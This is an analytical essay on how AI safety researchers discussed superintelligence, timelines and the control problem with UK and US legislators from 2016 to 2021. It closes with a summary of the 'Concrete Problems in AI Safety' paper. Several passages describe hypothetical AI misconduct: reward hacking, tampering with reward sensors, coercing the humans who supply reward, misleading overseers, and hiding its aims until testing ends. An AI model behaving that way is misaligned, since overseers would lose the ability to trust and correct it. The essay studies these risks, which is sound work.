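Cotton-Barratt's figures were hard to reconcile with Jennings's statement, which the committee had just heard, that general AI was an extremely long way off. In 2016, a date between 2040 and 2050 was 24 to 34 years away, within the likely lifetimes of most people in the room. Yet Cotton-Barratt said in his first answer that he agreed with the previous panel about the advances of the next five years, and soon afterwards that he agreed with them that more powerful AI might be everywhere in life "in decades to come". He may have been polite, or reluctant to contradict four senior scientists on his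 first appearance. No member seems to have noticed that the two panels disagreed about whether general AI might arrive in their lifetimes. Blackwood asked Moyes about the 10% figure, and he said he had no idea about general intelligence. At the end, she told the witnesses that both panels had sent the same clear message, that the technology was at an early stage and nobody knew where it was going.

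The other half of Blackwood's question, about the implications for society, was very broad, but Cotton-Barratt's first answer hardly touched it. He came back to it only after she mentioned an article in which Stephen Hawking and other scientists wrote that AI might turn out either wonderfully or disastrously for the human race. Cotton-Barratt thought the result might also fall between those extremes, but that if AI was going to transform society, it deserved attention even if it was decades away. He did not say what the worst outcome would be or how it might come about. He then said that Britain led the world in studying these questions, and listed the centres in Oxford and Cambridge. That was probably a shrewd thing to tell a committee on science policy, though he was describing his own field and employer.

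Cotton-Barratt never used the word "superintelligence" or mentioned extinction. He spoke of AI reaching human level in almost all domains, and then of "much more powerful systems", without saying how far they might surpass people. The committee's questions do not fully explain these omissions. No member asked him the Skynet question, which his institute had studied for years, but Blackwood's opening question gave him room to raise the subject himself. He may well have decided, after an hour that included references to *Terminator* and *Star Trek*, that raising it would hurt his credibility.

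### What he told legislators to do

Blackwood then asked what legislators should be thinking about now. Cotton-Barratt said it was too early for definitive answers to many of the long-term questions, and that legislators should not try to give them. But Parliament was going to make rules for the technology of the next few years anyway, and he said it should check that those rules would stay "robust to possibly quite radical improvements" in what the systems could do. He said that arrangements tend to last once set up, so a good start would help later, and other countries might follow it.

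The White House respondents mostly told officials what to fund and asked them not to regulate. Cotton-Barratt gave legislators a test they could apply to any bill, which follows from the written advice about upper limits. It is probably the most usable policy idea in this evidence. He did not fully say what a robust rule would look like, but he came closest when Green asked how much autonomy machines should have. He said the answer depends partly on what is safe with current technology, which is why people could now consider autonomous cars when ten years earlier they could not. For much more capable systems, he suggested the principle that machines might decide small things alone but should meaningfully consult a human on larger plans.

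That rule would still make sense if the machines became far more powerful, but it might not work. According to the academic argument, a machine with the wrong goals would have a reason to mislead the person it consults. He did not raise this with the committee.

Cotton-Barratt was more forthcoming about research. Stringer asked how anyone could verify that a system was doing what its makers intended if it could learn and change its plans. Cotton-Barratt said that this needed more work. Returning to the example of Go, he said that people understood how the program learned but not how it reasoned about the game. He added that a system may be clear to its programmers but opaque to its users or the public, and that people may understand its reasoning in detail or only in outline. Stringer asked whether patients could consent to treatment by a machine that nobody could question, and whether this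 would limit its use. "It could," said Cotton-Barratt, and Stringer called that a political answer. When pressed, Cotton-Barratt said that people might accept an opaque system if statistics showed it was safer, but that they would be giving something up.

Blackwood asked whether it was too early for research on verifying such systems, or whether too few people were doing it. Cotton-Barratt said the problem was mostly too few people. For most technologies it would be too early, he said, because research gets easier once there are real systems to study. He made an exception for AI only because its effects might be so extreme that it was worth trying "to design ahead". Bostrom and Yudkowsky had given a similar reason for starting early, but a large part of their argument was that the first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it. Cotton-Barratt's answer left that out, so a committee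 member could agree that AI was important and still expect to fix its mistakes as they appeared.

Green, an MP, came closest to the control problem and introduced the researchers' own term. He said that we would want some "value alignment" between machines and our moral codes, and asked how one would design it. Cotton-Barratt replied that many of the people concerned about AI's long-term effects worked on this. He said that once systems were too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything, their actions would still have to fit our interests, and that researchers were still only drawing up research agendas. Green took this to mean that social scientists should work alongside engineers so that the moral side did not fall behind. Cotton-Barratt replied only, "I agree."

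Green's reading was natural but incomplete, because even if everyone agreed on a moral code, nobody knew how to give a machine the goal of following it. One more sentence might have explained this problem.

Cotton-Barratt gave his best statement of the risk in his final answer to Blackwood. He said that getting machines to act in line with human interests might be easy or hard, and that reasonable people held both views, but that nobody should assume it would be easy. He asked the government to support academic research or do its own studies, with social scientists and lawyers involved. He asked the committee to accept only that the problem might be hard, a much weaker claim than Bostrom had made in his book and much easier to defend in a few minutes.

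Warman asked whether AI needed its own ethics council in addition to the one the government was planning for data science. Cotton-Barratt thought a council at the level of data science was about right for now, but that the question might need another look in a few years. According to the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study of FHI's influence, his testimony nonetheless informed the committee's recommendation of a standing commission on AI.

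### Bostrom before the Lords

Bostrom gave evidence at the Lords committee's first public session, on 10 October 2017. UK Parliament's *Academics and journalists give the 'big picture' on AI* (2017) lists him with Wooldridge and Wendy Hall, a Southampton computer scientist who was co-chairing a review of AI for the government. The three shared an hour. According to the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, the chair, Lord Clement-Jones, said they had probably seen the questions beforehand. After the introductions, he asked them, starting with Bostrom, for the biggest opportunities and risks of AI "over the coming decade".

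Bostrom first mentioned basic research, which might shed light on how the human brain works, then better search results for Google and better-targeted advertisements for Facebook. He thought self-driving cars might start to affect society within ten years, though it was hard to say. On surveillance, he said software could extract more information from recordings and messages, and mentioned that China was rolling out facial recognition to monitor the public. He said autonomous weapons might be another such application. He finished by saying that the most exciting uses of a new general-purpose technology are often not obvious at the outset.

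Clement-Jones had asked about risks as well as opportunities, but Bostrom did not call anything on his list a risk. He described surveillance as an area with obvious applications and facial recognition as "strategically relevant". Hall still remarked that most of his examples were "pretty negative". By a simple count, most were not, and perhaps she was responding to his book *Superintelligence* as much as to his answer.

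Asked what was holding AI back, he said that it was good at pattern recognition but had very limited ability to reason, use common sense or truly understand concepts and language. He called it an open question how far researchers would get with the unsolved problems in the next ten years.

On their own, these two answers would have given listeners little idea of what the book was about. Bostrom's 2014 argument concerns what a very capable machine would do in pursuit of its own badly chosen goals. In his examples of surveillance and weapons, the machine does what its owners want, and the danger comes from the owners. Governments can respond to that danger with existing tools, such as privacy law and treaties. His remarks about common sense are consistent with the book, where he never claimed that the machines of the time were close to general intelligence. But peers who heard those remarks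 without the rest of the argument could easily have been reassured.

Viscount Ridley brought up general AI by asking Wooldridge about his written evidence, which said there had been essentially no progress on it. Wooldridge called general AI the dream "that you see in Hollywood", of conscious, self-aware machines, and repeated, "possibly provocatively", that nobody had made substantial progress. He was tying general intelligence to consciousness, a confusion that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had tried to clear up for the White House a year before.

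Bostrom's own survey suggests that much of the difference between the book and the answer comes from the question.

 

Most of the survey's respondents expected human-level machines well after 2027, and superintelligence later still, so a witness discussing only the coming decade has good reason to leave superintelligence out. Bostrom gave these answers at the start of the session, before several more questions, so they show only how he chose to begin.

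The ten-year limit is only a partial explanation, however. The same respondents gave a 10% chance of human-level machines by 2022, five years after the session. Someone who took that figure seriously could have listed such machines among the decade's biggest risks. Bostrom could also have said that the coming decade was the time to work on control, as he had told the White House the year before. That would have answered the question as Clement-Jones put it, and the advance notice gave Bostrom time to think of it.

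On regulation, the witnesses may have been closer to what Bostrom had said in 2016. FinanceFeeds, a trade publication, reported on the session under the headline *Academics advise UK Parliament against implementing general AI law*. The headline fits Bostrom's letter to the White House, but a headline about three academics is weak evidence of what any one of them said.

### Written evidence from Cambridge

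CSER's submission to the same committee is a useful comparison because CSER could choose what to raise within the committee's published questions. Simon Beard submitted it, with input from three CSER colleagues and two people elsewhere. The executive summary of *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) has three parts and starts with the benefits of AI. Beard argues that the committee should care about the distribution of these benefits as well as their size.

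Beard's second topic is catastrophic risk from future advances. None of the questions he quotes mentions catastrophe, and he raises it under a broad question about the ethical implications of AI and how to resolve any negative ones. In the last part, he discusses what governments could do about the risks and warns that intervention could make the problem worse as well as better.

So an author could raise catastrophe before this committee without being asked about it. Beard may have put benefits first to win over the reader, or he may have been following the committee's questions. He still chose his words cautiously. The summary uses "catastrophic risk", while the centre's own name uses "existential risk", and humanity can survive a catastrophe.

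The committee received evidence from several connected research centres. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reports that its sister organisation, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, sent a separate submission, written mainly by its director, Stephen Cave, with help from staff at both centres. The University of Oxford reports that FHI also sent written evidence.

### A meeting about long-term risk

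Bostrom also spoke in Parliament at a session on long-term AI risks held by the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal group of MPs and peers. The session addressed the question "How do we make AI safe for humans?" The group's *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* names four experts: Bostrom; Shahar Avin of CSER; Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at Bath; and Edward Felten, the former White House official who had reported on the 2016 consultation. Martin Rees, a co-founder of CSER, also took part, apparently as chair. The group dates the meeting to 19 July 2017, but Bryson posted what seems to be her statement to it in July 2018, so the year is uncertain.

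Bryson's statement (2018) is the best evidence of the invitation's effect. She told the meeting that, like Felten, she wanted to talk about AI "with a very long-term view". Neither of them worked for an organisation devoted to existential risk, yet both discussed the distant future when the hosts asked about it. This makes it more likely that the ten-year question did much to shape Bostrom's answer to the Lords. His own remarks at the meeting would be a better test, but informal groups, unlike select committees, do not normally publish transcripts.

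## Did researchers really avoid timelines, superintelligence and science fiction?

Evidence from as early as 2016 and 2017 fits poorly with the common account that safety researchers kept dates, superintelligence and anything like science fiction away from officials. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave MPs the survey dates when the chair asked how close general AI was, and Huw Price put the word "superintelligence" in a heading. But Nate Soares gave the White House no date. Nick Bostrom also wrote to the White House in 2016, and he began his October 2017 appearance before a Lords committee with brain research and search results.

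Each part of the claim needs its own test, because a witness can talk about when AGI will come without mentioning what it might do. Price and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, look like the clearest counter-examples. OpenAI is an especially useful case because its staff gave Congress three written statements in nineteen months, to committees that had asked for different things.

### Price on the long term

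In April 2016, Price wrote in a personal capacity to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which had asked about the "social, legal and ethical issues" that robotics and AI raise. He said he would discuss only the long term, and benefits as much as risks.

Price's argument to the MPs for expecting superintelligent machines requires no theory of intelligence. Nobody knows how long the path to such machines is, he wrote, but each step will be worth a great deal of money or will matter for security, so people will keep taking the steps. They probably will, but they may not reach superintelligence, because companies could spend a century making profitable programs that each do one thing well. Price partly concedes this when he writes that the date may depend on an unknown number of conceptual advances.

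Price was also direct about dates. He cited Müller and Bostrom's survey and quoted a leading AI researcher who had recently called AGI "decades away". The researcher had meant to correct the popular impression that AGI was imminent, and the *Guardian* had reported his view under a headline about "sci-fi fears". Price instead wrote that AGI might be *only* decades away. A month later, Nick Jennings told the same committee that general AI was an extremely long way off. He and Price perhaps disagreed less about how far away it was than about whether anyone should start planning for it.

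Price relied on other people's authority for the most alarming part of his case. Besides Turing, he quoted Stuart Russell, who thought AGI would be "the biggest event in human history", for better or worse. Price himself wrote only that nobody knew whether AGI's effect would be good or bad.

He asked for a standing body under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser that would keep technologists, academics and policy-makers working together. He thought no single decisive intervention would work, because officials would be "scanning a moving horizon" for decades. The request was modest, and a researcher who had never mentioned superintelligence could have made it.

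### Brockman's case that AGI might come early

Brockman went further than Price on timing. When he appeared before two subcommittees of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology on 26 June 2018, his written testimony included a section titled "Why AGI could be developed sooner than commonly expected".

In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman used OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the usual definition, it covers only most paid work, but it requires a system to do that work better than people, not just as well. His examples were starting companies, making business deals and writing books. He thought AGI might also help with lawmaking, or even running countries.

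Brockman's argument started from the neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. Researchers had devised the current form in the 1980s, when computers could run only tiny ones. By 2012 computers were fast enough for a team that included his co-founder Ilya Sutskever to train a large one, which sorted images far better than any other method. On a difficult standard test, accuracy rose from 75% in 2011 to around 98% in 2017, while people scored around 95%. The same technique then replaced older methods in speech recognition and translation. Brockman concluded that one simple idea was matching a surprising range of human abilities as people ran it on bigger computers.

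So a lot depended on how much computing power would grow. Brockman wrote that AI rests on algorithms, data and computing power, and that data was becoming less of a limit because systems could generate their own. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota, for instance, played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. OpenAI had found that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, a 300,000-fold rise. Under Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware power every 18 months, the rise would have been 12-fold.

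These figures are slightly imprecise. A 300,000-fold rise is about 18 doublings, which take just over five years at that rate. Six years would give a rise of more than 1.5-million-fold. But the contrast with Moore's law still holds, because a 12-fold rise under Moore's law also takes just over five years. Brockman expected the trend to continue, and thought large yearly increases were possible for at least another five years. OpenAI was tracking more than 45 start-ups that were building new AI hardware.

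Brockman said OpenAI did not know whether the "incoming tsunami of compute" would produce AGI or whether researchers would have to wait for another breakthrough, and he thought it unwise to be too confident either way. This conclusion is weaker than the section's title suggests, but it is probably right, because computing power is only an input and Brockman offered no way to estimate how much ability a given amount would produce. He also pointed out that neural networks of the time usually had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has real ones, which could suggest either that AGI was far away or that the networks had a lot of room to grow.

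Brockman explained to Congress why AGI might come early but gave no year. Cotton-Barratt had given MPs dates from a poll, without explaining why AGI should come then.

### What Brockman said about the danger

Brockman's account of the dangers overlaps less with Bostrom's book. He called rapid change the "core danger" of AGI, because people might end up somewhere they did not want to be before they saw where they were heading. He expected the world to change more with AGI than it had since the 1500s. Bostrom had also worried about speed, but he feared that one machine would pull ahead of everyone, while Brockman feared that society would not be able to keep up.

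He asked whether all humans would "remain meaningful actors in society", or only those in countries with powerful AGI, or only those who owned a share of it. This was the closest he came to discussing existential risk, because if most people lost all influence forever, that might well count as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. But he presented it as a question of who would own and use the technology, which is how legislators already think about most technologies.

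The control problem is one item in a list of open questions. Brockman asked how to avoid systems that cause social harm "in blind pursuit of a poorly-specified goal", and called this the technological version of the collapse of Bear Stearns, a Wall Street investment bank, in March 2008. He did not explain what the bank's poorly specified goal was, but he presumably meant short-term profit.

The comparison with the 2008 financial crisis suited Congress because many members remembered the crisis and could see the point without a theory of utility functions. But it also makes the problem look more manageable than Bostrom thought it was. People inside a bank can notice that things are going wrong, and when Bear Stearns ran out of money, the Federal Reserve helped a rival buy it over a weekend. A superintelligence with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from intervening in this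 way.

Brockman told the subcommittees that nobody knew how hard it would be to make AGI follow its operators' values. He wrote that some people thought it would be easy and others thought it would be "unimaginably difficult". He also warned that a military race toward AGI would pressure people to deploy it before checking that it was safe.

He wanted governments to invest more in measuring where the field was, how fast it was moving and what might slow it down. Other established voices, he wrote, had tried to prevent panic by calling AGI nothing to worry about or "unfathomably far off". He advised against both panic and a lack of caution. He also wanted governments to lay the foundations for international coordination, starting with measurement, because officials in different countries who tracked AI progress would want to talk to each other and agree on common standards. The idea was practical,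 but because it committed nobody to anything, it would have done little by itself to stop the race he was worried about.

OpenAI had its own reasons to make AGI sound close. A member of Congress who believed Brockman's testimony would see OpenAI, a small non-profit laboratory, as one of the most important organisations in the country. Brockman wrote that AGI might create as much value as "100 Microsofts or more", and that OpenAI wanted everyone to have a fair share. He was describing what his organisation hoped to build as well as warning Congress about it.

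The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology had asked to hear about AGI. Its *Hearing Charter* (2018) states that the hearing's purpose was to understand the difference between narrow and general intelligence, and to examine research toward AGI and its "game-changing potential and implications".

The chairwoman, Barbara Comstock, raised a threat to civilisation that Brockman had not mentioned in his written testimony. In her opening statement, included in the printed record of the hearing, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she quoted Elon Musk's view that AI is a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" and asked whether people might one day lose control of machines they had made. But she said that AGI was decades away and that her constituents were more concerned about "less existential issues" such as privacy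 and jobs.

### OpenAI's other statements to Congress

Brockman had been more reserved in the Senate on 30 November 2016. In *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016), the Senate Commerce Committee promised a broad overview of the state of AI, including policy and the effects on commerce. Brockman accordingly wrote in *Statement of Greg Brockman* about American competitiveness, research funding, the shortage of trained academics, and contests like the one that had encouraged engineers to build self-driving cars.

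He began his case for safety with the internet. He wrote that its builders had treated security as an afterthought, and that hackers were still breaking into companies such as Target as a result. He wanted AI developers to think about safety, security and ethics as early as possible. He also wrote that the field was "moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones". By "general" he meant systems with several abilities that could improvise when they got stuck. The phrase could be read as a claim about AGI, but he did not discuss machines that surpass people.

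He had also asked for measurement in 2016, but for a different reason. He told the senators that it was very easy to sensationalise AI and that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades", so the public needed data to tell progress from hype. When he repeated the request in 2018, he was more concerned that officials would believe the people who told them not to worry.

Brockman gave a timeline during the discussion. According to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), the senators asked about long-term risks and brought up Musk's line about "summoning the demon", which was awkward for Brockman because Musk co-chaired OpenAI. Brockman thought general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away", and that it was more important to work on questions people could answer now. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, recalled the same estimate when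 he later testified to the Senate.

Brockman did give a timeline. His range of ten to a hundred years from 2016 meant 2026 to 2116, and it began well before the dates in the 2040s that Cotton-Barratt had given MPs. He attached no probabilities, so a senator could have taken the range either as a warning or as a reason to ignore the subject.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, testified to the House Oversight Committee on 18 April 2018, ten weeks before Brockman appeared before a different House committee. The committee's *Game Changers* (2018) lists bias, ethics, global competitiveness, privacy and transparency as the challenges it wanted to consider. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018), Clark chose to concentrate on ethical norms, the workforce and measurement.

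Most of Clark's examples were recent. People had used AI to put celebrities' faces into pornographic films, and could do the same to politicians. Someone might convert a cleaning robot to deliver a bomb. He also set out job forecasts that varied widely. McKinsey, for example, thought AI could destroy between 400 million and 800 million jobs by 2030 and create between 555 million and 890 million. He devoted one short paragraph to safety, warning that AI systems make mistakes that "seem alien" even to their developers and could cause accidents.

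He wanted more funded PhD places, retraining programmes and an agency to measure AI, perhaps the National Institute of Standards and Technology. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports for the government before it closed in 1995.

In Clark's testimony, AGI appears only in OpenAI's charter, which he attached at the end as an example of a public commitment that other companies might copy. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

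Brockman and Clark worked for the same organisation and testified to the same chamber in the same year, but they had different jobs, so the subject of the hearing may not explain the whole difference between their testimonies. However, Brockman's own two statements differed almost as much. His first was about competitiveness and his second was about AGI.

### Cambridge witnesses and extreme risk

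If the question matters this much, researchers should have been most open when officials asked about catastrophe. They had two good opportunities in 2021: a House of Lords inquiry into how the government assesses risk and a Cabinet Office consultation on national resilience.

The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021) was a very receptive audience. Its members included Martin Rees, who had co-founded CSER, and Lord Browne, a visiting researcher there. When the committee heard evidence on technology on 13 January, Simon Beard of CSER said that he was going to sound "a bit like a doom-monger", but that the committee had invited an existential risk expert. He then talked about the food supply's dependence on technology, electricity generation that drives climate change, and bugs in computer systems.

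Beard complained that the government's risk assessment looked only at the immediate future. He said technological risks would not reach their full extent for years, but people needed to act on them now. Bostrom had made almost the same argument for early work on superintelligence, but Beard did not apply it to AI that surpasses people. Rees gave the witnesses a limited chance to discuss such AI when he asked them to look "somewhat ahead in AI", but he was asking about cyberattacks, and Beard kept to that subject.

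Stephen Cave of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared AI with the steam engine. He said a committee studying steam 200 years earlier might have made rules to stop boilers from exploding but missed the industrialisation of war and the rise of communism. He wanted officials to start from the outcomes they feared, such as civil unrest or the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI might make each more likely. This was a good argument against treating AI as a single risk, but it left little room for the scenario in which AI itself is the whole problem.

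The only witness who mentioned existential risk from AI was John Thornhill, a journalist at the *Financial Times*. He told the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning that experts disagreed about it, with Stuart Russell at one end of the range and the roboticist Rodney Brooks at the other.

CSER's researchers were plainer in writing, at least about the stakes. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, Avin, Sundaram and colleagues defined a global catastrophe for the same committee as one that kills perhaps a tenth of humanity or, on a lower threshold, more than 10 million people. They defined existential risks using Bostrom's wording about the "premature extinction" of intelligent life, and explained that any response has to come beforehand because recovery is impossible.

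But the worked examples in the evidence to the peers were disease and climate change. AI appears among several technologies that need policies, and the most specific proposal about it concerns arms control for military AI, especially where it involves nuclear weapons. The evidence discussed extinction but mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence. Soares and Bostrom had told the White House about such AI but left out extinction.

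Four of those five authors also worked on *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk* (Maas, Cooke and colleagues, 2021), CSER's 27 September 2021 response to the Cabinet Office. This time they and their colleagues listed "unaligned artificial general intelligence" alongside nuclear war, climate change and some pandemics as things that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

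Five days earlier, the government had published an AI strategy that named non-aligned AGI as a long-term risk, and Maas and colleagues quoted the passage with approval. The timing suggests that researchers found the term easier to use once officials had used it, though it doesn't prove that Maas and colleagues would otherwise have left AGI out.

Maas and colleagues also disputed ministers' suggestion that it might not be practicable to plan for "statistically unlikely" existential risks. They answered that space agencies plan for large asteroid strikes, which have perhaps a one in a million chance of happening in the next century. Other risks are much more likely. In some models, the chance of nuclear war is as high as 1.17% a year, which compounds to nearly 60% over a lifetime of about 78 years.

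They offered no such number for AGI in that argument, so a sceptical official could accept every calculation and still put AGI in the same category as asteroid strikes. Their AI proposals would have been useful either way: outside audits, teams that try to break systems before release, a way to share incident reports, and permanent government monitoring of AI progress.

### Who brought up science fiction

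A witness who tells a committee that AI is nothing like *The Terminator* mentions science fiction without relying on it. In most of this evidence, politicians brought up the films and researchers tried to distance themselves from them. Graham Stringer asked the Commons panel about Skynet. Comstock named *Blade Runner*, *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* before her witnesses had spoken. Her colleague Daniel Lipinski told the same hearing that Congress needed to be ready, because it would probably have to deal with some of the questions science fiction raises about intelligent robots.

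Researchers disclaimed science fiction for different purposes. When Soares rejected Hollywood's story in addressing the White House, he kept the claim that machines might be dangerous but gave a different reason for it. Cave wanted to correct the public's picture of existing technology. He told the Lords that contemporary AI was much closer to what people used to call big data than to *The Terminator*, and he worried that frightened people would refuse useful tools, such as those for medical diagnosis. The comparison is accurate for the systems he was talking about, but it doesn't bear on what later systems might do, and a peer could easily have thought it covered both.

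Price disclaimed nothing. His warning against putting the subject off because it seemed "too much like science fiction" at least admits the resemblance.

Thornhill also recommended science fiction. He wondered whether its writers might be "better guides than policy analysts" to how technologies combine, and asked the peers to imagine swarms of drones with facial recognition loose in a city. Campaigners had made a film with much the same idea, *Slaughterbots*, in 2017. The committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, said that the committee was going to question science-fiction writers and asked Thornhill to send in some questions for them. Researchers may have continued to fear ridicule even after some officials no longer ridiculed such ideas.

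### Ten documents compared

The table scores ten pieces of evidence on the five features introduced at the start of this account, and also lists the subject that officials had set.

| Evidence | Subject set by officials | AI that surpasses people | Extinction or existential risk | Dates | Present-day examples | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, Commons, April 2016 | Social, legal and ethical issues of AI | Yes, "superintelligence" | No, but machines may "take control" | Within the century, perhaps "decades away" | AI's commercial value | Standing body on long-term AI |
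| Cotton-Barratt, Commons (oral), May 2016 | Robotics and AI; how close is general AI? | Yes, "much more powerful systems" | No | 50% chance by 2040–2050 | Go program, driverless cars | Rules that survive rapid progress, research |
| Soares, White House, July 2016 | Eleven topics, including control | Yes | No | None | Tax codes, company regulation | Research, no broad regulation |
| Bostrom, White House, July 2016 | Eleven topics, including control | Yes, in passing | No, but "serious risks to human society" | By 2050 | Road safety, diagnosis | Research, no regulation yet |
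| Brockman, Senate, November 2016 | State of AI, policy, commerce | No | No | None in writing; 10 to 100 years when asked | Hacked companies, driverless cars | Research funding, contests, measurement |
| Clark, House, April 2018 | Bias, ethics, competitiveness, privacy | Only in the attached charter | No | None | Faked videos, jobs | Ethical norms, PhD places, measurement |
| Brockman, House, June 2018 | Narrow and general AI | Yes, AGI | No | "Sooner than commonly expected" | Faked videos, Bear Stearns | Measurement, international coordination |
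| Beard, Lords (oral), January 2021 | Risks from technology | No | Only to describe his job | None | Food supply, electricity | Ethics as a normal part of engineering |
| Avin and colleagues, Lords, 2021 | Extreme risks | No | Yes, defined | None | Covid-19, climate change | Foresight, arms control for military AI |
| Maas and colleagues, Cabinet Office, September 2021 | National resilience, including existential risks | Yes, "unaligned" AGI | Yes | None with the list of risks | Critical infrastructure, climate change | Audits, monitoring of AI progress |

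Researchers did not generally avoid the idea of AI that surpasses people. Six of the ten pieces of evidence include it, and a seventh has it in an attachment. Researchers were more selective about using the word "superintelligence", and only Price made it a topic under that name.

In 2016, three of the five witnesses gave a date with little or no prompting, and Brockman gave a range when senators asked. None of the five later texts gives a year for AGI, although Brockman argued at length about timing in his 2018 text. Researchers therefore seem to have stopped giving dates rather than always avoided them, though five documents are a small basis for a trend.

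Only two of the ten texts, both from CSER in 2021, discuss extinction or existential risk as part of their argument. Only Maas and colleagues connected either with AI, in one item of a list. None of the main requests in the ten texts would have limited how capable an AI anyone could build.

Knowing who employed a witness is a poor guide to how plainly they spoke. Of OpenAI's three statements, one is mostly about AGI and another discusses it only in an attachment. Price and Beard both worked for CSER, but Price was far more open about superintelligence. The year is not a much better guide, except on the subject of dates, because both open and cautious texts appeared in 2016 and again in 2018.

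The question officials asked best explains which of these topics a text discussed. The two texts that discuss existential risk went to inquiries about extreme risk or national resilience, Brockman wrote most about AGI for the hearing on AGI, and the White House had put control on its list before Soares and Bostrom wrote about it. But committees choose their witnesses, and one that wants to hear about AGI is more likely to invite a co-founder of OpenAI, so some of the question's apparent effect may be due to the speaker. These ten texts also come from well-known people and organisations, and a wider sample might look different.

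Two cases do not fit this pattern well. Beard was invited for his expertise in existential risk to speak to a sympathetic committee, in a session on technological risk, but he did not raise AI beyond human ability. Price was answering a general question about social, legal and ethical issues, yet he wrote about little other than AI beyond human ability.

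## How did reliability and accidents come to stand for the control problem?

Researchers could raise the control problem without mentioning superintelligence by talking about accidents. Officials already try to prevent accidents in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and they don't need a theory of intelligence to see why a machine that does the wrong thing is a problem. Much of the technical vocabulary came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which six researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published that June, a month before the White House stopped taking responses on AI. Two topics in Nick Bostrom's letter that summer, scalable oversight and reward hacking, have the same names as problems in the paper.

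Amodei and colleagues describe an accident as a case where a designer had some objective in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system "produced harmful and unexpected results". They set aside deliberate misuse, as well as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which they cite as an example of the "extreme scenarios" in public discussion. They argue that people can discuss accidents productively without such scenarios, and that using them can lead to imprecise speculation.

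"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) also adapted the superintelligence argument, but for other scientists. Stephen Smith told the White House that summer that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom presented it, so a paper that relied on it would have failed to persuade many of them. The researchers may also have thought that avoiding it made for better science, because anyone can run an experiment with a simulated robot and a vase. They didn't deny the larger worry, and they expected their approach to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. One of them, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute.

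### The cleaning robot

Most of the paper's examples concern an imaginary robot that cleans an office. Suppose its designer rewards it for moving a box across the room, and a vase is in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around takes longer and the reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every kind of damage in advance. Amodei and colleagues call this the problem of *negative side effects*. It is the Midas problem, and the vase plays the same role as the river in Stuart Russell's factory example. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms relies on the same reasoning.

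An obvious repair is to penalise change by reducing the robot's reward the more the room differs from its starting state. But then the robot would also try to stop everyone else from changing the room. It would be better for the designer to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, although a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

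Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising the robot for having influence, so that it would not take a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it did not plan to use the water. This comes close to Bostrom's point that machines have reasons to acquire resources. But influence is hard to measure. On one standard measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit, the same as any other on-off choice. A robot penalised for having options might also smash the vase now so that it could not break it later.

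*Reward hacking* means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes, and if it is rewarded for cleaning, it can make more mess to clean. A designer who notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach might reward bleach use, and the robot could then pour bleach down the drain. The reward also has a physical form, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and a sufficiently capable machine could tamper with it directly. If a person supplies the reward, the machine has an incentive to "coerce or harm them" to get it. This closely resembles Bostrom's example of a machine that pleases its sponsor by turning him into a grinning idiot.

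The third problem, *scalable oversight*, arises because good feedback takes too long to collect. The designer may want to know how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. The robot therefore learns from quicker signals, such as visible dirt, and must still work out that it may throw away a sweet wrapper but not a phone. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests an experiment in which a system sees its reward on a random 10% of attempts, to check whether it learns nearly as fast as it would if it saw every reward. The related worry about superintelligence is that people could not supervise a machine far more capable than themselves. The office inspector only needs more time, but people might not understand a superintelligence's plans however long they studied them.

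*Safe exploration* means learning by trial and error without making disastrous errors. The robot should try different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Designers can let it practise in a simulation, or limit it to situations from which it can recover, as a drone can experiment safely when it is high above the ground. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also worried about mistakes that nobody could undo. But while a drone's designers know that it must stay clear of the ground, nobody knew the equivalent limits for a superintelligence.

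The last problem is *distributional shift*, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it is later used in. A robot that learned to clean factory floors may use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash a pet with soap. Its designers want it to do well in new situations most of the time and to detect when it is doing badly.

Distributional shift resembles the treacherous turn because both are reasons to distrust good test results. The robot washes the cat because it has never seen one, so an examiner who puts a cat in the test will discover the fault. But a machine that was hiding its aims would pass that test, because it would leave the cat alone until the test was over.

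### Failures that people can see

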